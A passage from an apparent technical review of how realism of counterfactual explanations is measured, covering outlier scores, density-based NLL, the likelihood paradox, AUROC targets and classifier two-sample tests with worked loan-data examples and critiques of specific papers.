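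Bilkhoo and colleagues also report the average distance from each counterfactual to the closest 10% of real examples in the target class, and this score can disagree sharply with the LOF label. For a neural network trained on California housing data, the exact search for the nearest counterfactual had an average LOF label of 0.38, which means that 69% of its counterfactuals were inliers. ECCCo, whose objective includes a term meant to improve plausibility, averaged −0.61, or about 20% inliers. Their average distances to real examples were 0.21 and 0.20, so ECCCo looks much less realistic than the exact search on one score and about equally realistic on the other. Two settings of the paper's own method had the same distance, 0.16, but average labels of 0.72 and −0.26. LOF used only 20 neighbours, so it can pick up small gaps in the data that an average over a tenth of the target class smooths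 out.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest scores a point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest of the data. Each tree picks a feature at random, picks a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, divides the data there, and repeats this on each part. If five applicants earn £20,000, £22,000, £24,000, £26,000 and £100,000, a first split on income has a 92.5% chance (74/80) of isolating the highest earner and a 2.5% chance of isolating the lowest.

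The usual score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the point and c is the number expected for an ordinary point. Higher scores indicate outliers. With 256 examples per tree, c is about 10.2, so a point isolated after an average of 5 splits scores 0.71 and one isolated after 15 scores 0.36.

Papers on counterfactuals often turn the score into a label by choosing what share of real data to count as outliers. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) sets this share to 5%. It uses an isolation forest to reject unrealistic candidates during the search, partly because a forest can score a candidate before all its feature values are set. When a tree splits on a feature that has no value yet, the algorithm follows both branches. If the candidate would be an outlier whatever the missing values were, the search can drop it without trying those values.

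One example shows the kind of fault these labels identify. A person in US census data works 30 hours a week, and the model predicts a low income. Two of the four counterfactuals from DiCE, a widely used method, raise the working week to 97 hours, and the forest labels both as outliers. It accepts a counterfactual in which the person gets married and earns a degree. Many real people fit that description, but getting married and earning a degree is not obviously easier than working 97 hours a week.

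### All real data, or only the target class

The scores above can use either the whole dataset or only the target class as the reference set. DFKI lists both options for outlier scores, and the choice can matter more than the formula. Suppose an evaluator fits one Gaussian to all loan applicants and another to the approved half, where feature 1 is at least 0.

| Point | NLL, all applicants | NLL, approved applicants only |
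|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.88 | 5.32 |
| A | 2.72 | 3.09 |
| C | 2.03 | 2.40 |
| B | 1.33 | 1.70 |

The rejected original input looks more realistic than A or C when scored against all applicants, but it is by far the least realistic point when scored against approved applicants.

This difference matters most for adversarial examples. Suppose someone changes an image of a 3 so slightly that it still looks like a 3, but the model labels it 9. The changed image is close to many real images of 3s, so a score based on the whole dataset may well rate it as realistic. A score based only on 9s is more likely to rate it as unrealistic. Detecting such cases is a stronger reason to use the target class than the general wish for typical examples.

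But restricting the reference set also makes the score favour applicants who are typical of the approved group over those who would only just be approved. The densest point for the approved applicants is about (0.80, 0.64), well beyond the decision boundary, and its L1 distance from the original input is 3.44, compared with 1.00 for A. The restriction also leaves less data for estimating the density, which is a serious problem when the target class is rare.

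The evaluator must then decide whether to define class membership by true labels or by the model's predictions. Using true labels tests whether a counterfactual resembles real members of the class, even where the model has learned something else. If the evaluator uses predictions instead, the model's mistakes affect which examples are in the reference set. This choice is one place where realism can conflict with faithfulness to the model.

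### The densest point need not be typical

Even an exact density can be a misleading guide to what real data looks like. For 100 independent features, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, the density is highest at the centre, where every feature has its average value and the NLL is 91.9. Real examples have an average NLL of 141.9, so the density at the centre is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times the density at a typical example.

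Yet almost no real example comes near the centre. About 99% of them lie between 8.2 and 11.8 units away, and the chance of finding one within 1 unit is about 2 in 10⁸⁰. This is because a thin shell at a distance of 10 from the centre has 10⁹⁹ times the volume of an equally thin shell at a distance of 1, which far outweighs its lower density. Similarly, a person who was exactly average in 100 unrelated respects would be very unusual. An explanation method that minimises NLL moves counterfactuals towards the centre, where real examples are almost never found.

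A typicality test checks whether a point's NLL is close to the average for real data, and counts values that are too low against a point as much as values that are too high. In the example with 100 features, the NLL of real examples has a standard deviation of about 7.1. The NLL at the centre is seven standard deviations below the average, so the test rejects the centre.

The test works less well for a single point with few features. Loan applicants have an average NLL of 2.33. C differs from this by 0.30, A by 0.39, the original input by 0.44 and B by 1.00, so the test ranks B, the average applicant, as the least realistic. That makes little sense, because with two features many real applicants lie near the middle of the data, and nearly 10% have an NLL within 0.1 of B's.

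Passing the test does not guarantee that a point with many features is realistic either. A point with one feature at 10 and the other 99 at 0 has an NLL of 141.9, exactly the average, even though one of its values is ten standard deviations above the mean.

A more practical remedy for counterfactuals is to set a minimum density, as Artelt and Hammer do. The search is then for the nearest point that is dense enough, so moving further towards the centre has no benefit. In the loan example, minimising L1 distance subject to an NLL of at most 2.03 gives C. The researcher still has to choose the threshold, and a sensible way to do so is to check what share of real examples would fail it.

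The same reasoning applies to outlier rates. If an evaluator labels 5% of real data as outliers, it should also label about 5% of a set of counterfactuals that resembles real data. De Oliveira and colleagues report a rate of 1% for their method with a neural network on Taiwanese credit data. This is a good result if the aim is to avoid strange advice, but it doesn't make the counterfactuals more like real data than a set with a rate of 5%.

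### Density depends on the coordinates

Recording a feature on a different scale can change which of two values has the better NLL, even when the population is the same and both densities are exact. For example, if income in multiples of the median follows a standard lognormal distribution, its logarithm is standard Gaussian. The density is 0.66 at an income of 0.37 and 0.40 at an income of 1, so the lower income has the better NLL, 0.42 against 0.92. If the logarithm of income is recorded instead, the same incomes become −1 and 0, with densities of 0.24 and 0.40 and NLLs of 1.42 and 0.92. The median income is now scored as more realistic.

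The ranking changes because density is the amount of data per unit of length, and taking logarithms stretches some parts of the scale more than others. It stretches the scale by a factor of 2.72 around 0.37, which spreads the same people over more space and divides the density by 2.72, but it leaves the scale unchanged around 1. A change of units rescales every part equally, so it shifts all NLLs by the same amount and doesn't reorder them.

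Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, build a general objection on this. If someone re-encodes the data with an invertible function, a classifier that is never wrong can stay that way by first reversing the encoding. Whether something is an outlier should likewise not depend on how a computer stores it, but its density does. The choice of representation is arbitrary, and practitioners have trained classifiers on raw pixels, JPEG data and even encrypted data.

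Transforming a variable can even remove all differences in density. If the lender replaces each income with its percentile, the density is the same everywhere from 0 to 100, so every income gets the same realism score. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes the same failure in a search for unusual events against a known background. After a suitable transformation, the background has no low-density region to search, even though the unusual events are still there.

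One reply is to divide one density by another. A change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The second density is hard to choose. Dividing the density of the target class by the density of the whole population, which seems a natural choice, gives a ratio proportional to the probability of the target class at that point, by Bayes' theorem. The score would then measure how clearly an applicant belongs to the approved group, and someone with an absurdly high income could get an excellent score.

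The more modest reply is to choose coordinates in which equal differences mean roughly the same thing to people, and to report that choice. Logarithms are reasonable for income because a £5,000 rise matters more to someone earning £15,000 than to someone earning £150,000. The resulting score is useful but not objective. Switching to another score does not avoid the problem. Nearest-neighbour distance and LOF both depend on lengths, and an isolation forest chooses its split values at random along the scale, so taking logarithms changes the chance of isolating each point.

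### Learned densities can favour foreign data

A model that learns the density of images can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind it was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues drew attention to this in 2019, and researchers now call it the likelihood paradox. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that the standard example still holds for flow models. Models trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) or CelebA (celebrity portraits) gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. The effect was strongest when the training images were more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

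This can happen even when the model has no error, as in the example with 100 features. Suppose the foreign data has the same centre as the real data but half the spread. Its average NLL is 104.4, much better than the real data's 141.9, because it lies in the dense region that real examples hardly ever reach. A typicality test would detect the difference.

Researchers disagree about whether this explains the results with images. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports two rival explanations from earlier work. One is that the models estimate the density badly. The other is that the likelihood depends mostly on low-level features, which are similar across datasets, and hardly at all on the content of the image. If the second explanation is right, a counterfactual image could get a good NLL because it has smooth surfaces, even if it shows nothing recognisable.

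*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the main corrections that researchers have proposed, besides typicality tests:

- Likelihood ratios compare the likelihood with that from a second model, which captures general background features.
- Complexity corrections allow for the fact that simple images tend to get high likelihoods.
- Likelihood regret measures how much the likelihood would improve if the model were adjusted to fit that one input.
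- A criterion called WAIC penalises inputs on which several separately trained models disagree.

The paper objects that each of these still reduces the evidence to one or a few numbers.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that better density models would not solve the problem. Its example starts with a Gaussian model that fits the real data well and gradually replaces the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores correlations. The fit gets worse, but the model gets steadily better at detecting foreign data. *OOD Detection with immature Models* similarly finds that partly trained flows are mostly better at this than fully trained ones. So a lower NLL on real test data does not show that a model will score realism more accurately.

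Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) defend likelihood in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They attribute its failures in out-of-distribution detection to the properties of pixel space, and instead estimate the density of representations from a pre-trained image encoder. With a diffusion model as the estimator, likelihood then performs about as well as the best other methods. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's point that the coordinates matter, and suggests that good ones can be found. However, the score cannot reflect anything the encoder leaves out.

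All of this evidence comes from images, but many tests of counterfactuals use tables with a few dozen columns or fewer. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work on why the paradox rarely appears in tabular data. For a table like the loan data, a poor choice of bandwidth, coordinates or reference set is probably a bigger problem than the paradox.

### When a method optimises the score that judges it

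Judging a method by the NLL it minimised is circular, as Dembinsky and colleagues describe. It also tends to make the method's counterfactuals look more realistic than they are, because the search favours candidates whose density the model overestimates. Suppose that 100 candidates are equally realistic, and that the density model misjudges each one's log density by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best-scoring candidate will look better than it is by about 1.25 on average, which is close to the difference between A and B. Under a second density model with unrelated errors, that candidate would have no advantage on average.

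Some results are guaranteed by a method's design. Artelt and Hammer's method enforces a minimum density, so their finding that its counterfactuals lie in dense regions confirms that the constraint works. They also planned to have people judge plausibility, which would have tested something the method did not optimise. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* presents a method that seeks high density and compares it with others on average log density. The method came first on three of four datasets.

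*ACE* discards candidates that LOF labels as outliers, then scores the rest by "affinity", which is also computed from LOF. Affinity is e^(1 − LOF), capped at 1, so the counterfactual with savings of £13,000 would get 0.85 and the one with £600 would get 0.20. On German credit data, *ACE* averaged 0.94 and a competing method, BayCon, averaged 0.23. The filter alone would produce much of a gap like this, and affinity also makes up an eighth of the overall score used to rank the methods.

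*FCx* uses LOF in both roles even more directly. It trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals, partly by minimising their average LOF, and then reports LOF as its measure of realism. This biases the comparison in its favour, but FCx still did not get the best score. On the Adult census dataset, its two versions scored 1.11 and 1.23, while a version of DiCE that searches at random scored 1.03. On a larger census dataset, the two FCx versions scored 1.92 and 6.83. Training applies LOF to the network's compressed internal representation of each counterfactual, and the six other terms it minimises compete with LOF.

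The reference set is a bigger problem for *FCx* than the double role. The paper defines LOF by comparing each counterfactual only with other counterfactuals, not with real applicants. If a method told every applicant to earn roughly £10 million a year, the counterfactuals would be close together and would score close to 1. LOF therefore guarantees densely populated regions, as the paper claims, only if the population consists of the method's own counterfactuals.

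De Oliveira and colleagues separate the two roles better. Their search uses an isolation forest fitted to training data, while their evaluation uses a different type, the extended isolation forest, fitted to test data. With a neural network on the Adult data and three distance measures to minimise, the evaluation labelled 11% of their counterfactuals as outliers. It labelled 58% of those from MAPOCAM, the earlier method to which they had added the outlier filter. If they had used the same forest for both search and evaluation, their rate would have been zero by construction. The 11% shows how much the first forest missed, and the much higher rate for MAPOCAM is evidence that the filter helps. The check is not fully independent, because both forests rely on random splits and may overlook the same kinds of outliers.

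## What AUROC measures when counterfactuals are compared with real data

Density scores such as NLL rate one counterfactual at a time, whereas AUROC compares a set of counterfactuals with a set of real examples. It is the probability that a score ranks a random counterfactual above a random real example, counting ties as half. For m counterfactuals x′ and n real examples x, with NLL as the score s,

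$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(x'_i)>s(x_j)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s(x'_i)=s(x_j)]\Big)$$

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four real applicants have NLLs of 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.3, and three counterfactuals have NLLs of 1.7, 2.4 and 2.9. The first counterfactual has a higher NLL than one real applicant, the second has a higher NLL than two and ties with a third, and the last has a higher NLL than three. Counting the tie as half, the total is 1 + 2.5 + 3 = 6.5 out of 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.54.

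AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose we try to pick out the counterfactuals by flagging every point with an NLL above some threshold. At a threshold of 2.5, we flag one of the three counterfactuals and, wrongly, one of the four real applicants. The curve plots the share of counterfactuals flagged against the share of real applicants flagged for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the ranking probability.

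The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change of units, which shifts every NLL equally, does not affect it. Taking the logarithm of income can change the AUROC, because it can reorder the NLLs.

### Why the target is 0.5

If an explanation method always returns the same counterfactual, its AUROC is the share of real applicants with a lower NLL than that counterfactual. In the loan example, with the whole population as the reference set, a method that always returns A gets 0.75, one that always returns C gets about 0.50, and one that always returns B, the average applicant, gets 0.

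The value to aim for is 0.5, because a random sample of real applicants would get 0.5 on average. An AUROC near 1 means the counterfactuals lie in sparser places than real data, and an AUROC near 0 means they lie in denser places. In both cases they are easy to tell apart from real data. B has the lowest value of the three, but that doesn't make it the most realistic, since an inspector who flagged the points with the lowest NLLs, instead of the highest, would catch every copy of B.

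The two faults are not equally harmful. B is a plausible applicant, so a low AUROC, like a low outlier rate, is a good result if the aim is only to avoid strange advice.

The AUROC also depends on which group is treated as the positive class. If the evaluator computes the probability that the real example has the higher NLL, A gets 0.25 instead of 0.75. The distance from 0.5 is the same either way, which is another reason to report it.

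Small samples make the AUROC noisy. If 50 real applicants are compared with 50 others from the same population, the result falls between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of cases. With 500 in each group, the range is about 0.46 to 0.54.

### Counterfactuals for out-of-distribution inputs

*Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2023) measures minimality by L1 distance and realism by AUROC. It uses counterfactuals for an unusual purpose, to explain why an input is out-of-distribution. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on red triangles and blue circles receives a purple hexagon. Changing its colour gives a blue hexagon, which is closer to the training data but still has the wrong shape. Changing the shape as well gives a blue circle, which is in-distribution. Making the changes one at a time shows how much colour and shape each contributed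 to the hexagon being out-of-distribution.

To find the equivalents of colour and shape in tabular data, the method first applies principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with weighted sums of them that capture as much of the variation as possible. Then it looks for a small subset of these components from which a simple classifier can predict the class with confidence, while the remaining components carry little information about the class. The subset corresponds to shape and the remainder to colour. The method fits one Gaussian model to each part, using only data from the target class for the subset that predicts the class. Finally, it changes the input by gradient descent to lower the NLL under one model and then under the other.

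In a two-dimensional test, the in-distribution data formed two clusters centred at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). A foreign point that started at (0, 2) moved down towards the horizontal axis and then along it towards the centre of a cluster. The centre is the densest part of the cluster, so a method that keeps moving points towards it drives the AUROC towards 0, not 0.5.

Keshtmand and colleagues nevertheless treat a lower AUROC as better. A detector is already no better than chance at 0.5, and one that gets 0.05 would get 0.95 if its ranking were reversed. Their reading probably comes from work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, where a high AUROC means a good detector, so a low one might seem to mean that the counterfactuals pass for real data. They use AUROC to rate detectors in the same two-dimensional test, where they report 0.999 for detecting the foreign points with the sum of the two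 NLLs, against 0.908 with Mahalanobis distance.

The main experiments use five datasets: chemical analyses of wine, and medical records on diabetes, heart disease, thyroid function and fetal heart monitoring ("Cardio"). The researchers treated part of each dataset as out-of-distribution. This part was one of the classes in Wine, Thyroid and Cardio, everyone above the upper quartile of age in Diabetes, and everyone with angina brought on by exercise in Heart.

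They compared the two-step method with three existing ones. Counterfactual Instances (CFI) is Wachter's search with an L1 penalty. Counterfactuals Guided by Prototypes (Proto) adds a term that pulls the counterfactual towards a typical member of the target class. The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore real data, and adds a penalty for inputs that it restores badly. The L1 distances were as follows.

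| Dataset | Two-step | Proto | CFI | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 11.83 | 10.62 | 9.60 | 8.76 |
| Diabetes | 3.89 | 5.34 | 5.97 | 5.58 |
| Heart | 8.87 | 10.48 | 10.93 | 10.65 |
| Thyroid | 3.55 | 9.73 | 9.92 | 9.98 |
| Cardio | 10.93 | 21.12 | 21.96 | 22.40 |

The two-step method made the smallest changes on every dataset except Wine, although its objective does not penalise L1 distance. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest that working in two steps keeps the changes small. Another possible reason is that the methods were solving different problems. CFI, Proto and CEM had to change the label given by a neural network trained only on the in-distribution classes, and the paper describes CFI as going far across the decision boundary. The two-step method only had to make the input more like the training data, with no minimum improvement required for success.

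The AUROC results look very different depending on the target.

| Dataset | Two-step | Proto | CFI | CEM | Lowest | Closest to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.860 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Two-step | Two-step |
| Diabetes | 0.052 | 0.364 | 0.586 | 0.556 | Two-step | CEM |
| Heart | 0.382 | 0.384 | 0.580 | 0.606 | Two-step | CFI |
| Thyroid | 0.312 | 0.686 | 0.800 | 0.896 | Two-step | Proto |
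| Cardio | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.898 | 0.946 | CFI | CFI |

The two-step method has the best AUROC on four datasets if lower is better, but only on Wine if the target is 0.5. The biggest reversal is on Diabetes, where its 0.052 goes from best to worst. A randomly chosen counterfactual was in a denser region than a randomly chosen real patient about 95% of the time, so the counterfactuals were almost as easy to tell apart from real patients as they would be with an AUROC of 0.95. With 0.5 as the target, CEM's 0.556 becomes the best result on Diabetes, and CFI moves from last place to second.

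On Heart, CFI now ranks first and the two-step method last, but all four methods are between 0.080 and 0.118 from the target, so this dataset hardly separates them. On Thyroid, Proto and the two-step method are effectively tied, with Proto ahead by 0.002, but Proto's counterfactuals are too sparse and the two-step method's are too dense. On Wine and Cardio, the order of the methods does not change because all the values are above 0.5. No method did well on either dataset, since the lowest value is 0.860.

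AUROC and average NLL can also disagree. On Cardio, CFI had the worst average NLL of the four methods under both Gaussian models but the best AUROC. A few extreme counterfactuals can greatly raise the average NLL, but they hardly affect the AUROC, which depends only on the points' ranking.

Using 0.5 as the target also changes how the paper's tests of the method's parts should be interpreted. In one test, the researchers ran only the step that adjusts components unrelated to the class. This gave AUROCs of 0.344 on Diabetes, 0.404 on Heart, 0.600 on Thyroid and 0.868 on Cardio, all closer to 0.5 than the full method, with between a fifth and a half of its L1 distance. On Wine, the AUROC was 0.998, which is further from 0.5 than the full method's. The researchers conclude that the second step makes the counterfactuals much more realistic on Wine, Diabetes and Thyroid, but with 0.5 as the target,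 it does so only on Wine. Even so, the single step does what changing the hexagon's colour did, and a blue hexagon is an incomplete explanation even if its AUROC is good.

In another test, a single Gaussian model replaced the two used before. The AUROC on Thyroid fell from 0.312 to 0.232, and the paper reports this as the only dataset where the simpler version was more realistic. If realism is instead measured by distance from 0.5, Thyroid got worse and only Diabetes improved, with its AUROC rising from 0.052 to 0.190.

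Whatever the target, the comparison is also circular, because the two-step method minimises the same NLLs that the researchers wanted the AUROC to test.

### Training a classifier to tell them apart

Counterfactuals can get an AUROC of 0.5 from NLL without resembling real data. A method that gives every applicant the same counterfactual, C, gets about 0.5 because NLL reduces each point to a single number, and C's number is in the middle of the range for real applicants. A method that gave half the applicants B and the other half an absurd combination of values would also get 0.5, because the AUROCs of the two halves, 0 and 1, average to 0.5.

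A better inspector would learn what to look for from examples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, develop this idea, which they trace back to a 2003 paper by the statistician Jerome Friedman. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, and their version has five steps:

1. Label every example in one set 0 and every example in the other set 1.
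2. Shuffle them together and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how likely such a high accuracy would be if the two sets came from the same distribution.

If the counterfactuals and the real data come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. With equally large sets, its accuracy on N test examples is then roughly Gaussian, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). Guessing will reach an accuracy of at least 0.55 more than 15% of the time on 100 test examples, but only about once in a thousand tries on 1,000.

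Step 4 can use AUROC instead of accuracy, with the classifier's estimated probability as the score. For the method that always returns C, the classifier learns that one spot contains nearly all the counterfactuals, and the AUROC is practically 1. The AUROC would be the same for A and B. Direction is less of a problem here, because the classifier learns during training which way to rank the points. A lower AUROC is usually better, since a classifier that can't tell counterfactuals from real data gets about 0.5, and only chance or a fault in the set-up should push the value below that.

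The reference set matters even more for AUROC than for NLL. Suppose a method returned a random real applicant from the approved half as its counterfactual. These counterfactuals would still be detectable against the whole population, because half of real applicants have an income below the approval threshold and no counterfactual does. Scoring each applicant only by whether their income is below the threshold gives an AUROC of 0.75. If the reference set contained only approved applicants, the AUROC would be 0.5, as it should be for real data.

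### Held-out data, copies and repeated people

The classifier must be tested on examples it was not trained on, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training data. For example, one that gives each point the label of its nearest training example will label every training point correctly, even if the labels are random.

Splitting rows at random into training and test parts can give a misleading result when the rows are related. *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (Hudovernik, Jurkovič and Štrumbelj, 2024) describes this problem for databases with linked tables. When researchers join a table of customers to a table of purchases, each customer appears in several rows, so the rows are no longer independent and the classifier can beat 50% even if both databases come from the same source. The same could happen with a method that returns four counterfactuals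 for each applicant. If some are in the training part and others in the test part, the classifier can recognise the applicant, so all four should go in the same part.

Copies of real data cause the opposite error. Hudovernik and colleagues split real tables in half and used an exact copy of one half as the synthetic data. If the real version of a row was in the training set, the classifier tended to label its copy in the test set as real. If the copy was in the training set, it tended to label the real row as synthetic. Its accuracy therefore fell well below 50%. A popular software package reports 2·max(AUROC, ½) − 1, which turns every AUROC below 0.5 into 0, so the copied data got a perfect score. Explanation methods that return training examples as counterfactuals could get a perfect score the same way.

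*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) points out that a counterfactual image usually shares most of its pixels with the original, which artificially improves the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score that compares two sets of images. The paper therefore splits both the originals and the counterfactuals into two groups and compares the counterfactuals in one group with the originals in the other. A classifier test that compares counterfactuals with real data needs the same precaution.

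### A weak classifier misses differences

An AUROC near 0.5 can mean either that the counterfactuals are realistic or that the classifier is poor. Suppose the savings column in the loan data is shuffled, so that each applicant gets another applicant's savings. Each feature keeps its distribution, but the correlation of 0.8 between income and savings disappears. Logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, gets an AUROC of 0.5 however much data it has. Ranking applicants by the gap between the two features gives 0.73, because large gaps are much more common after the shuffle.

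Hudovernik and colleagues split real tables in half and compared the two halves, first with both intact and then with every column of the second half shuffled separately. Logistic regression gave the intact and shuffled versions the same score. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can use interactions between columns, identified the shuffled rows almost perfectly. Logistic regression could therefore miss counterfactuals whose only fault is an odd combination of ordinary values.

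Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, compared detectors on synthetic data that six generative models produced from eleven datasets. Tuned XGBoost consistently outperformed logistic regression and random forests. They warn that low detection accuracy may reflect either a weak classifier or good synthetic data.

The test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, also depends on sample size. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive a formula for it. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.55 and the test allows a 5% rate of false alarms, the power is about 26% with 100 test examples and 94% with 1,000. Using more data for testing leaves less for training, though, and flexible classifiers need more training data than simple ones. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the test unsuitable for small datasets for this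 reason. Cross-validation, which Hudovernik and colleagues use, eases the problem by using each example once for testing and in the other rounds for training.

The test is now commonly used to evaluate synthetic tables, and *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (2025) calls it the primary metric for their realism. Researchers run it in very different ways. *XGenBoost* (2026) tunes an XGBoost classifier over 32 trials and reports its AUROC on separate test data. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) reports held-out accuracy. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) uses logistic regression, which would give the shuffled loan data a perfect score. A good result from logistic regression is therefore much weaker evidence of realism than the same result from a tuned XGBoost model.

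### A strong classifier can notice the wrong things

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also tested images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. When the classifier worked directly on pixels, it detected generated bedrooms and faces almost perfectly, whether they looked good or bad, because it had learned to recognise faint checkerboard patterns that GANs leave behind. To measure how natural the images looked, the researchers had to run the test on features extracted from them by a network trained on ordinary photographs.

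Synthetic tables can contain small artifacts that make them easy to detect, much like the checkerboard patterns in generated images. Kapar and colleagues found that a leading generative model for tables sometimes produced fractional values for years of education, which are always whole numbers in the real data, and this made the synthetic records easier to detect. A gradient-based explanation method could similarly suggest an income of £34,217.38 when real applicants give round figures. A classifier would separate such counterfactuals from real data almost perfectly, even though rounding would fix them and the extra digits would mislead nobody reading the explanation. Anyone who gets an AUROC near 1 therefore needs to check which differences made the counterfactuals detectable.

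Kapar and colleagues use explanation methods, including counterfactuals, to find this out. One synthetic record in their census example describes a 17-year-old girl who left school after the seventh or eighth grade. The classifier gives it a 3.6% probability of being real. Some of the four counterfactuals for this record raise her level of education, while another leaves it unchanged but makes her 22 and raises her working week from 10 hours to 25. All four also change a statistical weight that shows how many people the record represents. Together they indicate that her age does not fit her schooling, which is more useful to know than a single AUROC for the whole dataset.

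### One number for a whole set

A good AUROC, meaning one near 0.5, can hide a few very bad counterfactuals. Suppose a method gives 990 people realistic counterfactuals that the classifier can't distinguish from real data, and gives ten people nonsense. Even if the classifier spots the nonsense every time, the AUROC is only 0.505. An evaluator can look for such cases by checking each counterfactual's own score, such as its NLL percentile or the classifier's probability that it is real.

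AUROC also does not use the original input. Shuffling the counterfactuals so that each applicant received someone else's would not change the AUROC. A method that gave every refused applicant the file of a random approved applicant would get an AUROC of 0.5 with any classifier when compared with approved applicants. For the applicant at (−1, −1), the average L1 distance to such a file is 3.44, compared with 1.00 for A.

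AUROC also does not measure whether counterfactuals are valid. If a method returned every refused application unchanged, the AUROC from NLL would be 0.5 with the whole population as the reference set, because refused applicants mirror approved ones in this example and their NLLs have the same distribution.

### Minimal counterfactuals gather at the boundary

A stronger objection is that a set of counterfactuals usually cannot be both minimal and indistinguishable from real data. In the loan example, the minimal counterfactual for any refused applicant raises her income to exactly 0, the threshold, and leaves her savings unchanged. Across all refused applicants, scoring these counterfactuals by NLL gives an AUROC of 0.49, which looks nearly perfect. But they all lie on the line where income is 0, so a classifier that flags incomes between 0 and 0.01 catches all of them and only 0.8% of real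 approved applicants.

Making the counterfactuals indistinguishable from approved applicants would require much larger changes. The average refused applicant is at about (−0.80, −0.64) and the average approved applicant is at about (0.80, 0.64). Counterfactuals with the same distribution as approved applicants would also have the same average, so the average change would have to be at least 1.60 in income and 1.28 in savings. That is an L1 distance of at least 2.87, which is 3.6 times the average of 0.80 for the minimal counterfactuals.

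The decision boundary in this example passes through the middle of the data. When classes lie far apart, as image classes do, minimal counterfactuals may end up in the gap between them. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) studZied this in the internal representations of image and language models. Its search method moves a point only until its label changes. The paper distinguishes searches that end near real examples of the target class from those that cross the boundary into a region with few such examples.

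The outcome depended heavily on the model being explained. Two models of handwritten digits differed in accuracy by only 0.01, but the share of inputs whose label the search could change within a fixed distance differed by 65 percentage points. Retraining only the last layer, which sets the decision boundary, also changed the results but barely changed accuracy. If two papers apply the same explanation method to different models, a difference in AUROC may therefore come from where the models' decision boundaries lie.

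Making counterfactuals realistic does not always add so much distance. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) finds that leading explanation methods often produce unrealistic counterfactuals. The paper repairs these with data-cleaning techniques, so that each one obeys logical rules that hold in a set of real examples. On four datasets, the repairs added relatively little distance. This does not contradict the calculation for the loan example, because the repairs have to meet a much weaker requirement. Each counterfactual has to be possible, but the whole set does not have to be distributed like real data. For someone who receives a single explanation, the weaker requirement seems right.

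AUROC can come closer to this if the evaluator compares the savings of minimal counterfactuals with those of real applicants whose income is close to the threshold, rather than comparing the counterfactuals with all approved applicants. The counterfactuals would then no longer be penalized for lying at the boundary. Ranking by low savings gives an AUROC of 0.74, because the counterfactuals keep the savings of people with lower incomes. The same fault makes A unusual, and the classifier that used only income would have missed it.

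## Tests on counterfactuals known to be good or bad

Some researchers have tested metrics on counterfactuals they already knew to be good or bad, because a metric's formula doesn't show how often its faults matter in practice. A metric fails if it ranks an obviously bad counterfactual above a good one.

Researchers can know in several ways whether a counterfactual is good or bad. Real members of the target class are realistic by definition, and images from an unrelated dataset are not. Researchers can also plant a feature in the training data so that they know what a model should have learned. If the possible inputs are few enough to list, they can compute the smallest valid change. Otherwise they judge by eye, which is convincing only when the differences are large.

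### IM1 and IM2

Two realism scores, IM1 and IM2, have received the most testing of this kind. They come from Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*. Both use autoencoders, the networks that compress an input and then restore it. An autoencoder that has seen only 3s during training usually restores a 3 better than a 5. IM1 compares the errors of two such networks:

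$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\|x'-AE_t(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'-AE_o(x')\|_2^2+\epsilon}$$

where x′ is the counterfactual, AE_t is an autoencoder for the target class, AE_o is one for the original class, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better, and a value below 1 means that x′ looks more like the target class than the original class.

IM2 compares two restored versions of the counterfactual with each other:

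$$\mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\|AE_t(x')-AE(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1+\epsilon}$$

where AE is an autoencoder for all classes together. A low value is supposed to mean that the target class describes the counterfactual as well as the whole dataset does.

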